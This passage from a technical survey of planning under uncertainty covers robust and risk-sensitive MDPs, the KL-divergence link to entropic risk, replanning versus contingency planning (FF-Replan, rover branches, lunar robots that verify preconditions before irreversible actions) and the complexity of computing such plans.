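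Designers often assume independence anyway, because the only harm it can do is make the plan too cautious. It gives the opponent more models to choose from, so the guarantee still holds. How much caution it adds depends on the problem. For a robot hand that is less reliable than expected, it may add none, because a low chance of success is usually the worst case in every state. Buffet and Aberdeen describe a problem where it adds far more, in which a footballer shoots left or right and the goalkeeper dives one way with an unknown probability. If the model lets that probability depend on the shot, then in the worst case the goalkeeper always dives towards the ball and the footballer never scores.

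### Caution as distrust of the model

Robust planning seems to have little to do with the shape of a utility function. For exponential utility, though, caution about chance and distrust of the probabilities are mathematically the same thing. The link is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far an alternative distribution Q is from the model's distribution P:

KL(Q, P) = q₁ ln(q₁/p₁) + … + qₙ ln(qₙ/pₙ)

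It is 0 when Q = P and positive otherwise. For a random reward X, the entropic risk measure satisfies

−(1/β) ln E_P[e^(−βX)] = the minimum over Q of E_Q[X] + KL(Q, P)/β

The left side is the certainty equivalent of a cautious planner that fully trusts P. The right side describes a risk-neutral planner facing an opponent who may replace P with any Q but incurs a penalty for the change. A larger β reduces the penalty for a given change.

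*Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (2026) gives a short derivation, which starts from the opponent's best choice. Let Z = E_P[e^(−βX)], and define Q* by

qᵢ* = pᵢ e^(−βxᵢ) / Z

This raises the probability of low rewards and lowers that of high ones. Taking logarithms gives ln(qᵢ*/pᵢ) = −βxᵢ − ln Z, so for any Q

KL(Q, P) = KL(Q, Q*) − β E_Q[X] − ln Z

Dividing by β and rearranging,

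E_Q[X] + KL(Q, P)/β = −(1/β) ln Z + KL(Q, Q*)/β

The last term is never negative and is 0 only when Q = Q*, so the minimum is −(1/β) ln Z, the left-hand side of the identity.

Suppose a gripper works with probability 0.72, success is worth 1, failure is worth 0, and β = 1. The left-hand side is −ln(0.72 × e^(−1) + 0.28) = 0.607. The table shows what the opponent can achieve by changing the probability of success:

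| Success probability under Q | Average reward | Penalty KL(Q, P) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.72 | 0.720 | 0 | 0.720 |
| 0.6 | 0.600 | 0.033 | 0.633 |
| 0.486 | 0.486 | 0.121 | **0.607** |
| 0.3 | 0.300 | 0.379 | 0.679 |
| 0 | 0 | 1.273 | 1.273 |

The opponent does best by lowering the chance of success to 0.486. Lowering it further would increase the penalty by more than it reduced the reward.

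A user who chooses β because they dislike gambles therefore also gets some protection against wrong probabilities. Under any true distribution Q, the average reward is at least the computed certainty equivalent minus KL(Q, P)/β, so the guarantee weakens as Q moves away from the model's distribution P.

However, if success is worth 10 instead of 1 and β stays at 1, the opponent lowers the probability of success to about 0.0001, although the evidence about the gripper is the same. *InFlow* (2026), which applies the identity to energy storage, explains that a fixed caution parameter penalises departures from the model but does not limit how wrong the model can be. With a limit of KL(Q, P) ≤ 0.121, the opponent could lower the probability only to 0.486 at either stake. The user has to choose the size of the penalty, whereas the limit can be set from data. A planner with a limit can find its worst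 case by searching for the penalty at which KL(Q, P) equals the limit.

Osogami (2012), in *Robustness and risk-sensitivity in Markov decision processes*, extended the identity to plans with many steps. For a finite number of steps without discounting, maximising expected exponential utility gives the same actions as a robust MDP in which the opponent can change the probabilities at every state and incurs a KL penalty each time. (The printed formula multiplies the penalty by the caution parameter but should divide by it.) The extension works because of the chain rule for KL divergence, which splits a penalty on a joint distribution into a penalty on its first part and an expected penalty on what follows (*The Uniqueness of Exponential Second-Order Expected Utility*, 2026). The opponent's choices at different states are therefore separate, as in a rectangular set, so the planner can work backwards.

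*Soft Robust MDPs and Risk-Sensitive MDPs* (Zhang, Hu and Li, 2023) extends the equivalence to discounted problems without a time limit and to many other risk measures, provided the planner applies the measure at every step.

Osogami also gives a robust reading of conditional value at risk (CVaR). When the user averages over the worst half of cases, the opponent can change the probabilities without penalty but can at most double the probability of any outcome. With the gripper, the opponent doubles the chance of failure from 0.28 to 0.56, so the gripper is worth 0.44. This explains why the nested planner overestimated the cost in the earlier ten-step example, because it let the opponent double the chance of the bad outcome at every step, from one half to certainty.

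### Why the power function is different

Pimentel and Brem's V^(1−R) might seem to offer the same protection, because it is an exponential function of log V. If c is the certainty equivalent of a gamble, then

ln c = (1/(1−R)) ln E_P[e^((1−R) ln V)]

This is the entropic formula with X = ln V and β = −(1−R). Since β is now negative, the last term of the derivation, KL(Q, Q*)/β, is never positive. The formula therefore gives a maximum instead of a minimum:

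ln c = the maximum over Q of E_Q[ln V] − KL(Q, P)/(1−R)

The imaginary opponent is now a helper that shifts probability towards good outcomes. *Unifying Entropy Regularization in Optimal Control* (2025) points out that the choice between minimum and maximum determines the attitude to risk, and *Provably Efficient Offline Discounted Reinforcement Learning under Recursive Entropic Risk* (2026) likewise associates a negative β with risk-seeking. Pimentel and Brem's planner is still risk-averse about V, but it is risk-seeking relative to averaging log V, which is more cautious than any setting they allow.

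For the even-chance gamble between V = 0.9 and V = 0.1, averaging log V gives a certainty equivalent of 0.3. At R = 0.5, the helper raises the probability of the good outcome from 0.5 to 0.75, and the certainty equivalent after the penalty is 0.4, as before. If a gamble can end in the worst state, where V = 0, the helper gives that state a probability of 0.

The power function therefore provides no floor of the kind that exponential utility does. The formula gives only a ceiling on how well log V can do under other probabilities. Above R = 1 the sign changes back and the opponent returns, but Pimentel and Brem's range stops just short of that point. Their cautious plan did slightly better than the bolder one when the hand was worse than expected, so the power function can still help in a particular problem. There may also be a robust reading that uses another measure of distance, but this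 identity does not supply one.

### Averages, percentiles and bad tails

Taking the worst case over models is simple, but a user may find it too cautious when the worst model is very unlikely. If the designer can say how likely each model is, other criteria become available. Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes*, describe several of them in a common form. Each first works out a plan's average return under every possible model, and then turns the resulting distribution into one number:

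- A *multi-model* planner takes the mean over the models.
- A *percentile* planner takes the return that the plan will reach with a chosen probability, such as 90%.
- A CVaR planner takes the mean over the worst share of models, such as the worst tenth.

Buffet and Aberdeen's two actions show how these criteria differ. Suppose the doubtful action's success probability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.1 and 0.5, and the robot keeps repeating whichever action it starts with. The known action costs 3.33 on average.

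| Criterion | Cost of the doubtful action | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Plan with the mean probability, 0.3 | 2.90 | Doubtful |
| Mean over models | 3.52 | Known |
| Median over models | 2.90 | Doubtful |
| Cost that 90% of models stay below | 6.33 | Known |
| Mean over the worst tenth of models | 7.47 | Known |
| Worst model | 8.90 | Known |

The first two rows differ because a success probability below the mean raises the cost more than one equally far above the mean reduces it. Planning with the mean probability is therefore not the same as averaging the cost over the possible probabilities. The percentile rows depend on which percentile the user chooses and don't reflect how high the costs beyond it are. CVaR includes those costs, so its figure is higher than the 90th percentile.

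A robot can do better than any plan in the table if it learns while it acts. Each failure of the doubtful action is evidence that its success probability is low. The best plan is to try the doubtful action up to three times and then switch to the known one, which has an average cost of 3.16 over the models. But the robot has to count failures to follow this plan, so the right action no longer depends only on where the robot is.

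Here the unknown probability stays the same throughout. If nature instead drew a new one for each try, the robot could learn nothing from past failures. Each try would succeed with the mean probability of 0.3, and repeating the doubtful action would cost 2.90. The distinction also affects how hard the problem is. According to Benyamine and colleagues, multi-model planning is NP-hard when nature draws the model once, but ordinary backward calculation solves it when nature redraws the model at every step. Percentile planning is NP-hard in both cases.

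In *RASR*, Hau, Petrik and colleagues (2022) apply the entropic risk measure to uncertainty about the model and randomness in the outcomes together. They prove that if the model is redrawn at every step, the planner can use the mean probabilities and keep the same caution setting. This result doesn't cover a gripper that either can or cannot lift a particular block, because that fact stays the same from one try to the next.

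### Which criteria allow backward planning

A planner can apply the worst-case criterion state by state, but it is extreme. Benyamine and colleagues prove that, under fairly general conditions, the mean is the only milder criterion that can be applied this way, and that even the mean works only if the model is redrawn at every step.

Their theorem is about discounted MDPs with uncertain probabilities. The risk measure must depend only on the distribution of returns over the models, must never give a lower score to a plan that does at least as well under every model, and must not give everything the same score. The question is whether the value of a state always equals the measure applied to one step plus the discounted values of the next states. This has to hold for every problem in which the uncertain probabilities in different states are independent and the range of possible models is convex.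 The measures that pass are:

| How nature chooses the model | Measures that pass |
|---|---|
| Once, at the start | Worst case, best case |
| Afresh at every step | Worst case, best case, mean |

A one-action example shows why the mean fails when the model is fixed. In each step a machine earns 1 and then keeps running with probability X, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Each step counts half as much as the one before. Averaged over X, the machine is worth 2 ln 2, or about 1.386. The backward equation instead gives 1 + ½ × ½ × 1.386 ≈ 1.347. It uses the average X of ½ for the next step and then values the machine as if it were new, but a machine that is still running probably has a high X.

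The theorem's proof uses a small MDP to show that any measure that passes must have two properties. Doubling every return must double the score, and the score of a sum of independent amounts must be the sum of their scores. The entropic measure lacks the first property, as the gripper example showed when success was worth 10. CVaR lacks the second, because two independent amounts seldom have their worst results together. By an existing theorem, monotone measures with the second property are mixtures of entropic measures with different settings. The first property then allows only the settings that give the worst case, the mean and the best case, and a final step rules out mixtures of these three.

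Marthe and colleagues' theorem allows exponential utility, but it covers random outcomes with known probabilities and no discounting. Osogami's equivalence is also unaffected, because it penalises the opponent for changing the probabilities and uses no distribution over models.

The theorem rules out only a general method that keeps one value per state and nothing else. Benyamine and colleagues do not claim that the other criteria are unusable. A planner may be able to apply them by recording more in the state, such as the number of past failures, or by searching over whole plans. It could also apply a risk measure afresh at every step, although the result is then harder to interpret.

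### Outcomes missing from the model

All these methods assume that the designer has listed what can happen and is unsure only how likely it is. *Synthesizing Robust Plans under Incomplete Domain Models* relaxes this assumption by letting the designer mark where an action's description may be incomplete. If a gripper may have a fault that lets it lift only light balls, "the ball is light" becomes a *possible precondition* of picking one up. If the gripper may also be dirty, "the ball gets dirty" becomes a *possible effect*. The designer can give each possibility a probability; otherwise the planner uses one half.

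Each such mark is either true or false, so K marks give 2ᴷ complete models. The robustness of a plan is the total probability of the models in which it reaches the goal. In the paper's example, a plan has two actions and the model has three marks. The first action achieves the goal unless a possible precondition turns out to be real. The second is a backup that may or may not achieve the goal. The third mark does not affect the goal. The plan therefore fails only if the precondition is real and the backup does not work, which has a probability of ½ × ½ = ¼. It succeeds in six of the eight models and has a robustness of 0.75. If the designer thinks the precondition is 90% likely to be real, the plan's robustness falls to 1 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55.

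The backup can help only if the plan continues after the first action fails, so the method assumes that an action has no effect when its preconditions do not hold. It then turns each mark into a hidden fact that is fixed from the start but unknown to the robot, so that an existing planner for uncertain starting states can solve the problem.

The method still depends on the designer knowing where the model may be incomplete. It assumes that the true model is one of the 2ᴷ candidates, and that facts the designer has not listed for an action, even as possibilities, neither affect the action nor are changed by it.

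A utility function cannot make up for an omission. Suppose a plan has a probability ε of ending in a state v that nobody listed, and otherwise behaves as modelled. Its true expected utility is

(1 − ε) × EU(listed outcomes) + ε × U(v)

but the planner computes only EU(listed outcomes). Two plans with the same listed outcomes get the same score whatever the shape of U, even if one of them is far more likely to end in v. The opponent in the KL identity is no help either. Osogami restricts it to outcomes that have some probability under the model, because the penalty for any other outcome would be infinite.

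Listing the outcome, even with a rough probability, greatly changes the calculation. Suppose the gripper has a 1% chance of breaking the arm, an outcome worth −5, and its chance of success drops from 72% to 71%. With β = 1, the opponent raises the chance of a broken arm from 1% to 73%, and the certainty equivalent falls from 0.607 to −0.71. If the designer leaves out the broken arm, its probability stays at 0 for every value of β.

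## When is it worth planning for failures in advance instead of replanning?

A robot that meets an outcome nobody listed can still observe its new situation and replan. It could handle ordinary failures the same way. The planner would write a list of steps as if every action were certain to work, and write a new list whenever something went wrong. It would need no branches or probabilities, and it could use existing fast programs for classical planning.

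### Planning as if everything will work

*FF-Replan* (Yoon, Fern and Givan, 2007) describes a program that turns a probabilistic problem into a deterministic one, where each action has a single certain result, and passes it to a classical planner called FF. The robot follows the resulting plan until it reaches an unexpected state, and FF then plans again from there.

Yoon and colleagues tried two ways of removing chance from a planning problem. One keeps only the most probable outcome of each action. The other turns every outcome into a separate action, so FF can choose between "pick up the block" and "try to pick up the block and drop it" as if the robot could decide which would happen. Keeping every outcome helps when progress depends on an improbable one. In one travel problem, the robot has to repeat an action with a very small chance of success until it works. The version that kept only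 the most probable outcomes failed in all 30 attempts, and the version that kept every outcome succeeded in all 30.

The most-probable-outcome version won the International Probabilistic Planning Competition in 2004, where most of its rivals were based on MDPs. In 14 of the problems, which involved stacking blocks or delivering boxes, no failure was permanent. The most-probable-outcome version succeeded in all 30 attempts at each of 12 of these problems. Yoon and colleagues later tested the every-outcome version, which succeeded in every attempt at all 14.

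Both versions struggled when a failure could lead to a dead end:

| 2004 problem (successes in 30 attempts) | Most probable outcome | Every outcome | Best other planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks that may explode | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| A drive with few spare tyres | 7 | 7 | 30 |
| Tower of Hanoi with a risky shortcut | 0 | 11 | 17 |

In the tyre problem, one route has spare tyres along it and the other has none. A planner that ignores the possibility of a flat tyre has no reason to prefer the route with spares. In the exploding-blocks problem, putting a block down may set it off and destroy whatever is underneath. The best strategy is to keep putting the block down on something unimportant until it explodes, then build the tower. A planner that assumes there will be no explosion treats these extra steps as unnecessary.

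Yoon and colleagues ran the every-outcome version on the 135 problems from the 2006 competition, which they had not entered. Averaged over the nine kinds of problem, it reached the goal in 77% of attempts, compared with 54% for the official winner, FPG. It did best even on three of the five kinds with dead ends, and they attribute this mainly to its ability to handle large problems. They also found that some of the problems were easier than they seemed. In many of the tyre problems, for example, the driver did not need to choose the route carefully. They called their program a strawman and hoped other researchers would soon beat it.

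A planner with a high success rate can also waste many actions. In the 2006 blocks world, FF-Replan's successful runs took 73 actions on average, while another planner, FOALP, solved every problem in about 37.

### Walking into a dead end

Little and Thiebaux (2007) replied in *Probabilistic planning vs replanning* with conditions for when a problem needs a planner that takes account of probabilities. They called such problems "probabilistically interesting". *Probabilistically interesting planning problems* (2018) explains these conditions informally and describes their smallest example.

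Suppose you are stuck on a roof because your ladder has fallen. If you call for help, someone will certainly put the ladder back. You could also climb down without it, but there is a 40% chance that you will fall and break your neck. Calling for help is a strong plan, meaning it is certain to reach the goal. But climbing down takes fewer steps and will most likely succeed, so a replanner that considers only the most probable outcome of each action will choose it. So will a replanner that can pick any outcome and looks for the shortest plan. If you then fall, replanning can't help, because no plan can reach the goal from there.

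A problem is probabilistically interesting only if there is more than one path to the goal and the robot's choice of action affects which path it follows. There must also be a dead end that the robot can avoid, but not trivially. At some point on the way to the goal, the robot must have two actions that could both still lead there, one of which is more likely to end in the dead end. The ordinary blocks world doesn't qualify because the robot can always pick up a dropped block again. Neither does a problem in which the robot runs the same risk whatever it does.

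One kind of replanning does solve the roof problem. It gives each outcome of probability p a weight of −ln p and looks for the path with the lowest total weight. Adding these weights is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so this is the single most probable path to the goal. Climbing down has a weight of −ln 0.6 ≈ 0.51 and calling for help has a weight of 0, so the planner calls for help. Little and Thiebaux's conditions therefore identify problems where ignoring probabilities is dangerous, but not every replanner fails on every such problem.

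The most probable path can still belong to a poor plan. Suppose one action reaches the goal with probability 0.6 and otherwise destroys the robot. Another leads to one of two rooms with equal probability, and the robot is certain to reach the goal from either. The best path through the first action has a probability of 0.6, while each path through the second has a probability of 0.5. A planner that picks the most probable path therefore chooses the first action, although the second always succeeds. To avoid this mistake, it would have to add up the probabilities of the paths, as Pimentel and Brem's planner does at every action.

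Yoon and colleagues suggested two ways to reduce the danger without building a full conditional plan. With *policy rollout*, the program simulates each possible next action many times, using FF-Replan to choose the actions that follow, and takes the action with the best average result. In a trial on the 2006 exploding-blocks problems, this did significantly better than FF-Replan alone. With *hindsight optimisation*, the program draws many random futures in which the result of every action is fixed in advance, and makes a plan for each. It then takes the action that most often comes first in those plans. Both methods take more computing time than plain replanning.

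### When replanning is enough

Little and Thiebaux's conditions are about the chance of reaching a goal. When plans differ in the time or other resources they use, or in the value of their results, a replanner can do badly even if there are no dead ends. For example, in Koenig and Simmons's blocks world, a replanner that can plan on any possible outcome and looks for the quickest plan would choose a plan that might take three minutes but averages 21 over one that always takes six. It assumes that the most helpful outcome will always happen, whereas a max-min planner assumes the least helpful one will.

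Pimentel and Brem's caution setting has no effect on such a replanner, just as it has none on max-min search. In the earlier stacking problem, suppose the robot could instead put the block on a shelf for a guaranteed V = 0.95. Stacking averages at most 0.881, but the replanner assigns it V = 1 and stacks at every value of R. If the block falls, the replanner assigns 0.8 to a retry, so it risks breaking the block by trying again instead of accepting 0.5.

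Replanning loses nothing in some cases. Suppose a failed action changes nothing and the robot can repeat it. An action that costs c and works with probability p then costs c/p on average. If p is the same for every action, the plan with the lowest cost when everything works also has the lowest average cost, because every plan's cost is divided by the same number. If the probabilities differ, that plan may no longer be the best on average. A plan with one action that works one time in ten takes ten tries on average, while a plan with two actions that each work nine times in ten takes about 2.2.

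Replanning must also be quick and use few resources, and the robot must have nothing to gain from looking before it acts. Many everyday tasks nearly meet these conditions, so preparing a response to every possible failure in them would be wasted work.

### Where to put a rover's branches

Planetary rovers operate under very different conditions. Mausam, Smith and Thiébaux use an experimental rover called K9 as their example in *Probabilistic Temporal Planning*. Its wheels may slip, it may have to drive around obstacles, and it may lose track of the rock it is heading for, so nobody can predict exactly how much time and energy a drive will take. They list four problems with replanning: limited processing power, safety, lost opportunities and dead ends. For example, a rover that stops to replan may miss a measurement that is possible only during certain hours.

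Asking people on Earth for a new plan takes longer still. According to *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), the autonomous systems used in space so far follow procedures that engineers checked beforehand, and they stop safely and wait when something happens that the procedures do not cover. Some mistakes are also permanent. In 2009 the Mars rover Spirit broke through a crust of sulphate and got stuck, and months of commands from Earth failed to free it.

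Mausam and colleagues consider the alternatives to replanning difficult too. A plan with large reserves of time and energy wastes them when all goes well, and they describe conditional planning as very difficult. A practical compromise is to begin with one main plan and add only the most useful branches. The benefit of adding a branch at a given point is

gain = the sum, over the states s the rover might be in at that point, of P(s) × max(0, EU_branch(s) − EU_plan(s))

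The maximum is there because the rover can ignore the branch whenever the main plan is at least as good.

An invented example shows that the best place for a branch may come before the failure it guards against. A rover is to drive to a far rock and drill it (V = 1), but it may arrive with too little power to drill, which gives V = 0. Halfway there, its power gauge reads high with probability 0.6 and low with probability 0.4. After a high reading it arrives with enough power 90% of the time, and after a low one only 20% of the time. The main plan therefore succeeds with probability

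0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62

The designer can add a branch halfway that sends the rover to a nearer rock if the reading is low, for a guaranteed V = 0.5. Another option is a branch on arrival, where the rover takes a photograph (V = 0.2) if it doesn't have enough power to drill.

| Branch | Gain at R = 0 | Gain at R = 0.5 | Gain at R = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halfway, go to the near rock | **0.120** | **0.203** | 0.268 |
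| On arrival, take a photograph | 0.076 | 0.170 | **0.275** |

A risk-neutral planner puts the branch halfway, when the rover still has enough power to do something more useful than take a photograph. Above about R = 0.76, a branch on arrival adds more expected utility than the halfway branch. It ensures that the rover achieves something, while the halfway branch leaves a 6% chance that it achieves nothing.

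Adding one branch to the plan changes the gains from the others. With the halfway branch in place, the risk-neutral gain from the branch on arrival falls from 0.076 to 0.012, because most of the rovers that would have run short of power have already turned aside. Engineers who have to check every branch before sending the plan may decide that such a small gain doesn't justify the extra work. A planner that adds branches one at a time should recalculate the gains after each addition, but it may still miss two branches that are useful only together.

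A rover with enough computing power and time to replan on arrival would get the benefit of the photograph without preparing for it. But it might miss the better opportunity halfway. Drilling is still possible at a low reading, so a replanner that assumes the rest of the drive will go well keeps driving.

### Looking ahead while replanning

A system can plan for some failures without making a complete conditional plan. Three systems from 2026 replan as they go, but they also account for what might go wrong, or which of their assumptions might be false, before choosing the next action.

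One is for pairs of household robots that cooperate on tasks such as collecting food. Each robot sees only part of the house, and a language model plans its actions. Seo, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *From Assumptions to Actions*, noticed that the model's written reasoning contains scattered assumptions, for example that the food is in the living room. Their system, PCE, has the model arrange these assumptions into a tree with a true and a false branch at each one, up to three assumptions deep. At the end of each path is an action, such as searching a room or asking the other robot. The model estimates how likely the path's assumptions are to be true and how much the action would then help, and the system scores the path as

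score = likelihood × gain − λ × cost

where λ sets how much costs matter. Costs include the distance to travel and the length of any message. The robot takes the action with the highest score, then plans again.

This resembles risk-neutral expected utility, except that PCE scores each path separately. Suppose the food has a 0.4 probability of being in the living room and a 0.3 probability of being in each of two kitchen cupboards. If each cupboard has its own path in the tree and the costs are equal, the living room scores highest, even though the food is in the kitchen 60% of the time. The replanner that looks for the single most probable path makes the same mistake. PCE's likelihoods are also a language model's guesses rather than measured frequencies.

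Seo and colleagues compared PCE with four other language-model systems, CoELA, REVECA, CaPo and CoTS, which rely more on messages between the robots. In ten household tasks using GPT-4o mini, PCE finished in 42.8 steps on average, compared with 46.8 for REVECA and 60 or more for the rest. In 24 larger tasks, it delivered 87.5% of the objects, compared with 81.3% for REVECA. It also performed best with two other small language models. Some of the gain came from sending fewer messages, 1.7 per household task compared with 6 or more for the other systems. When Seo and colleagues removed the tree or the scoring, the average rose to about 47 steps, so both help. But a wrong guess in these tasks usually adds only a few steps, so they are a mild test of planning for failure.

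*Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (Chowdhury, Sakib et al., 2026) studies tasks where a wrong move can end the attempt. Its planner, CoLaP, uses a world model, a neural network trained on recorded images to predict the results of actions. Such a model normally predicts one future, which is roughly the average of the possible ones. If a robot crossing thin ice either gets across or falls through, the prediction lies somewhere in between, so the planner doesn't account for the possible fall. CoLaP instead samples eight possible futures for each plan and minimises the expected time to the goal.

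In their example, the direct route over the ice takes 10 steps, but the robot falls through half the time and is stuck until the attempt ends at step 50. A detour takes 20 steps. The expected times are

0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 50 = 30 for the ice, and 20 for the detour

so the detour is better. The limit on the length of an attempt determines how much a dead end counts. If attempts ended at step 25, the ice would average 17.5 steps and CoLaP's criterion would favour it. Without any limit, every route with a risk of falling through would have an infinite expected time, however small the risk.

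CoLaP also lets a plan branch once, after its first or second step. It sorts the sampled futures into two groups according to what the robot would see at that point, and each group can either continue with the main plan or switch to an alternative. This lets the planner account for the value of information. Suppose one of two doors is locked at random. Guessing takes 14 steps on average, while first checking a switch that shows which door is open takes 12, including 2 extra steps for the check. Hindsight optimisation would never check the switch, because it plans for each sampled future as if the open door were already known. The robot never follows CoLaP's alternative directly. It carries out two steps of the main plan and then replans, so the branch only helps choose those steps.

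Chowdhury and colleagues compared CoLaP with nine other methods on nine simulated tasks, with 200 attempts per task. CoLaP succeeded in 66.8% of attempts on average. The next-best method, which also sampled futures but planned a single sequence of actions, succeeded in 60.0%, and the world model's original planner in 45.4%. A version that ranked plans by CVaR, which puts more weight on the worst futures, succeeded in 58.1%, so extra caution did not help here. CoLaP did worse than the next-best method on all three tasks that involved moving objects. In one of them, the safe route around a pit was too long for a planner that looked only five steps ahead.

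Branching helped little in most of the tests. On four tasks with hidden dangers, removing it lowered the success rate only from 91.4% to 88.9%, while planning with one predicted future instead of eight lowered it to 70.1%. In those tasks the robot gets no warning before it falls, so it has nothing to base a branch on. Chowdhury and colleagues prove that branching can improve a plan only if, before the irreversible outcome, the robot observes something that changes what it should do next. The locked-door task meets this condition, and branching raised the success rate there from 59% to 87% when a perfect simulator replaced the learned model.

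Huang and colleagues' lunar robots use a different rule for actions that cannot be undone. In one mission, a module in a lunar base's power unit has failed, and the recorded spare turns out to be unusable. The only working modules are in units that are switched on. Removing one permanently damages its connector, so the robot must ask Earth for permission. A reply takes about five minutes, and Earth will soon drop below the horizon.

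A foundation model (a large general-purpose AI model) proposes the steps, and a separate program decides whether the robot may carry them out. The robot may take a reversible action on an unverified assumption, because a mistake only loses time. Before an irreversible action, it must verify every precondition, using the set of measurements that needs the fewest resources and finishes in time. If no set of measurements can do this in time, the robot stops. Huang and colleagues state the overall problem as minimising the expected mission time subject to these constraints. They prove that if its sensors are right, the robot never takes an irreversible action on a false precondition, whatever the foundation model proposes, but they do not prove that the rule gives the shortest expected time.

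They compared this rule with two others, using the same foundation model and a detailed simulation of nine missions that involved faults, obstacles or wrong records. One rule, based on an earlier program called the K-replanner, requires the preconditions of every action to be verified. The other follows FF-Replan and allows an action unless a precondition is known to be false.

| Rule | Verifies before reversible actions | Verifies before irreversible actions | Runs completed | Median mission time |
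|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Only after a failed guess | Yes | 25 of 27 | 991 s |
| K-replanner | Yes | Yes | 25 of 27 | 1,098 s |
| FF-Replan | No | No | 24 of 27 | 801 s |

The FF-Replan rule was the fastest and completed almost as many runs. But in a simpler simulation with 21,000 trials per rule, it took an irreversible action whose precondition was false in about 7% of trials, while the other two rules never did. The guarantee depends on accurate sensors. When Huang and colleagues made 5% of the readings wrong, their own rule allowed such an action in 2 of 1,000 trials.

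They also tested procedures written in advance, using two existing space systems, PLEXIL and EUROPA. Neither completed any of the seven missions with unforeseen problems, while the new system completed 20 of 21 runs. After engineers studied six of the problems and revised the procedures, PLEXIL completed four of those missions and EUROPA completed all six. On routine deliveries, the prepared procedures took less than eight minutes and the new system took 20 minutes.

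These times exclude the foundation model's computing time, because Huang and colleagues stopped the mission clock while it ran. In a typical run, the new system's planning calls took 744 seconds, which would have increased the median mission time by about three quarters. If a rover has to wait that long while its battery drains or Earth sets, a prepared branch can be worth having even for a failure that replanning could handle.

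## How can such plans be computed for large problems?

Pimentel and Brem's planner searches a tree with (bk)^d end points, where b is the number of actions in each state, k is the number of outcomes for each action and d is the maximum number of actions. With four actions and two outcomes, the tree has 262,144 end points at a depth of six and about 69 billion at a depth of twelve. At a million end points a second, the first tree takes a quarter of a second and the second takes 19 hours. Pruning removes some of this work, but the growth is usually still exponential.

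### What complexity theory rules out

Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk (1998), in *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning*, studied how hard it is to decide whether any plan reaches a goal with a probability above some threshold. The answer depends on how the designer writes the problem down. One way is to list every state. Another is to describe states by facts, as STRIPS does, which is much shorter because 30 facts can describe about a billion states. The table combines their results with earlier ones:

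| Kind of plan | States listed one by one | States described by facts |
|---|---|---|
| Any plan | P-complete | EXP-complete |
| Any plan with a moderate number of steps | P-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| A small branching plan without loops | NP-complete | NP^PP-complete |

"Complete" means that the problem is among the hardest in its class. Programs can solve problems in P in time that grows only as a power of the length of the description. Mathematicians have proved that no program can always solve EXP-complete problems that quickly. PSPACE problems need only a moderate amount of memory, but every known method for the hardest of them can take exponential time. NP^PP contains problems that a program could solve by guessing a plan and then adding up its probabilities, though even the adding up is hard.

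The middle row covers Pimentel and Brem's kind of problem. If the designer describes states by facts, no program can solve every such problem quickly unless P equals PSPACE, which few researchers believe.

These results are about the chance of success, but they carry over to expected utility. The chance of success is a special case, so maximising expected utility is at least as hard. A designer can also go the other way by adding a final lottery that reaches a goal from state s with probability U(V(s)). The chance of success is then equal to the original expected utility. This works for every allowed R, so caution does not move the problem into a harder class. (Unlike Koenig and Simmons's rewriting, this one doesn't have to build step-by-step costs into the probabilities.)

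The best plan may be too large to write down, because it may need separate instructions for exponentially many states. Littman and colleagues therefore looked at small plans. In their example, someone on a beach can dig a moat, which works half the time, or build a sand castle, which works half the time with a moat and a quarter of the time without one. The fixed plan of digging twice and then trying once to build succeeds with probability 0.4375. A small branching plan, in which the person digs up to three times, stops once there is a moat, and then tries once to build, succeeds with probability 0.469 and needs only 1.75 digs on average.

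Looking only for small plans makes the problem easier when facts describe the states, but harder when the designer lists them one by one. With a list, a plan smaller than the list cannot give every state its own action, so the planner cannot choose the best action for each state separately.

All these results concern the worst case, and many practical problems have features that make them easier.

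### Merging repeated states

Different histories often lead to the same state. In the slippery blocks world, moving block 1 and then block 3 to the table gives the same arrangement as moving them in the opposite order. The tree contains a separate copy of this state for each order, and Pimentel and Brem's program evaluates both.

A planner can avoid this by keeping a table of values and best actions, with one entry for each combination of state and number of steps left. Before evaluating a state, it checks whether the entry already exists. Five blocks have 866 possible arrangements, counting those with a block in the hand, so a six-step plan needs at most 5,196 entries. Doubling the depth to twelve steps doubles this limit to 10,392, while it squares the number of end points in the tree.

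Merging is exact when utility depends only on the final state. If costs accumulate, their totals must also match, unless utility is linear or exponential. If pruning stops the evaluation of a state early, the planner has only an upper bound on the state's value and must not store that bound as the exact value.

The table grows quickly with the number of blocks. Ten blocks have about 105 million arrangements, and most of them are irrelevant to any sensible plan from a given starting point.

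### Searching only the promising part

AO\* is a method for finding the best plan in an AND/OR tree without building the whole tree. It needs an estimate of the best expected utility that the robot can still obtain from each unexplored state. The planner repeats three steps:

1. Follow the action that currently looks best at each state, through all its outcomes, until reaching an unexplored state.
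2. Add that state's actions and their outcomes to the tree, with estimates for the new states.
3. Recalculate the values above it, taking averages over outcomes and the maximum over actions, and update the best actions.

The search stops when the plan with the highest estimated value contains no unexplored states. This plan is certain to be optimal if the estimates are *optimistic*, meaning never below the true values. The true value of every rejected action is then no higher than its estimate, which is itself no higher than the value of the chosen plan.

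In the earlier stacking problem, the robot can do no better than V = 0.8 after dropping the block. Using this as the estimate, a risk-neutral planner values stacking at no more than 0.72 + 0.28 × 0.8 = 0.944. If a shelf offers a guaranteed 0.95, the planner chooses it without working out what to do after a drop. If the shelf offers 0.87, the planner has to explore the drop. It finds that the retry is worth 0.576, which makes stacking worth 0.881, so it correctly decides to stack. An estimate of 0.5 would be too low and make the planner wrongly choose the shelf, as a depth limit of one action did.

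A replanner that assumes the most helpful outcome always happens can supply optimistic estimates. It never underestimates the best V that the robot could reach, though it is a poor guide to what the robot should do. A cautious planner can apply U to this estimate of V. It can often get a closer estimate by solving the risk-neutral problem first and applying U to the best average V. This second estimate is also never too low, because U is concave and so the average of U(V) is never more than U of the average V. After a drop, the two estimates at R = 0.5 are √0.8 = 0.894 and √0.576 = 0.759, and the true value is 0.707.

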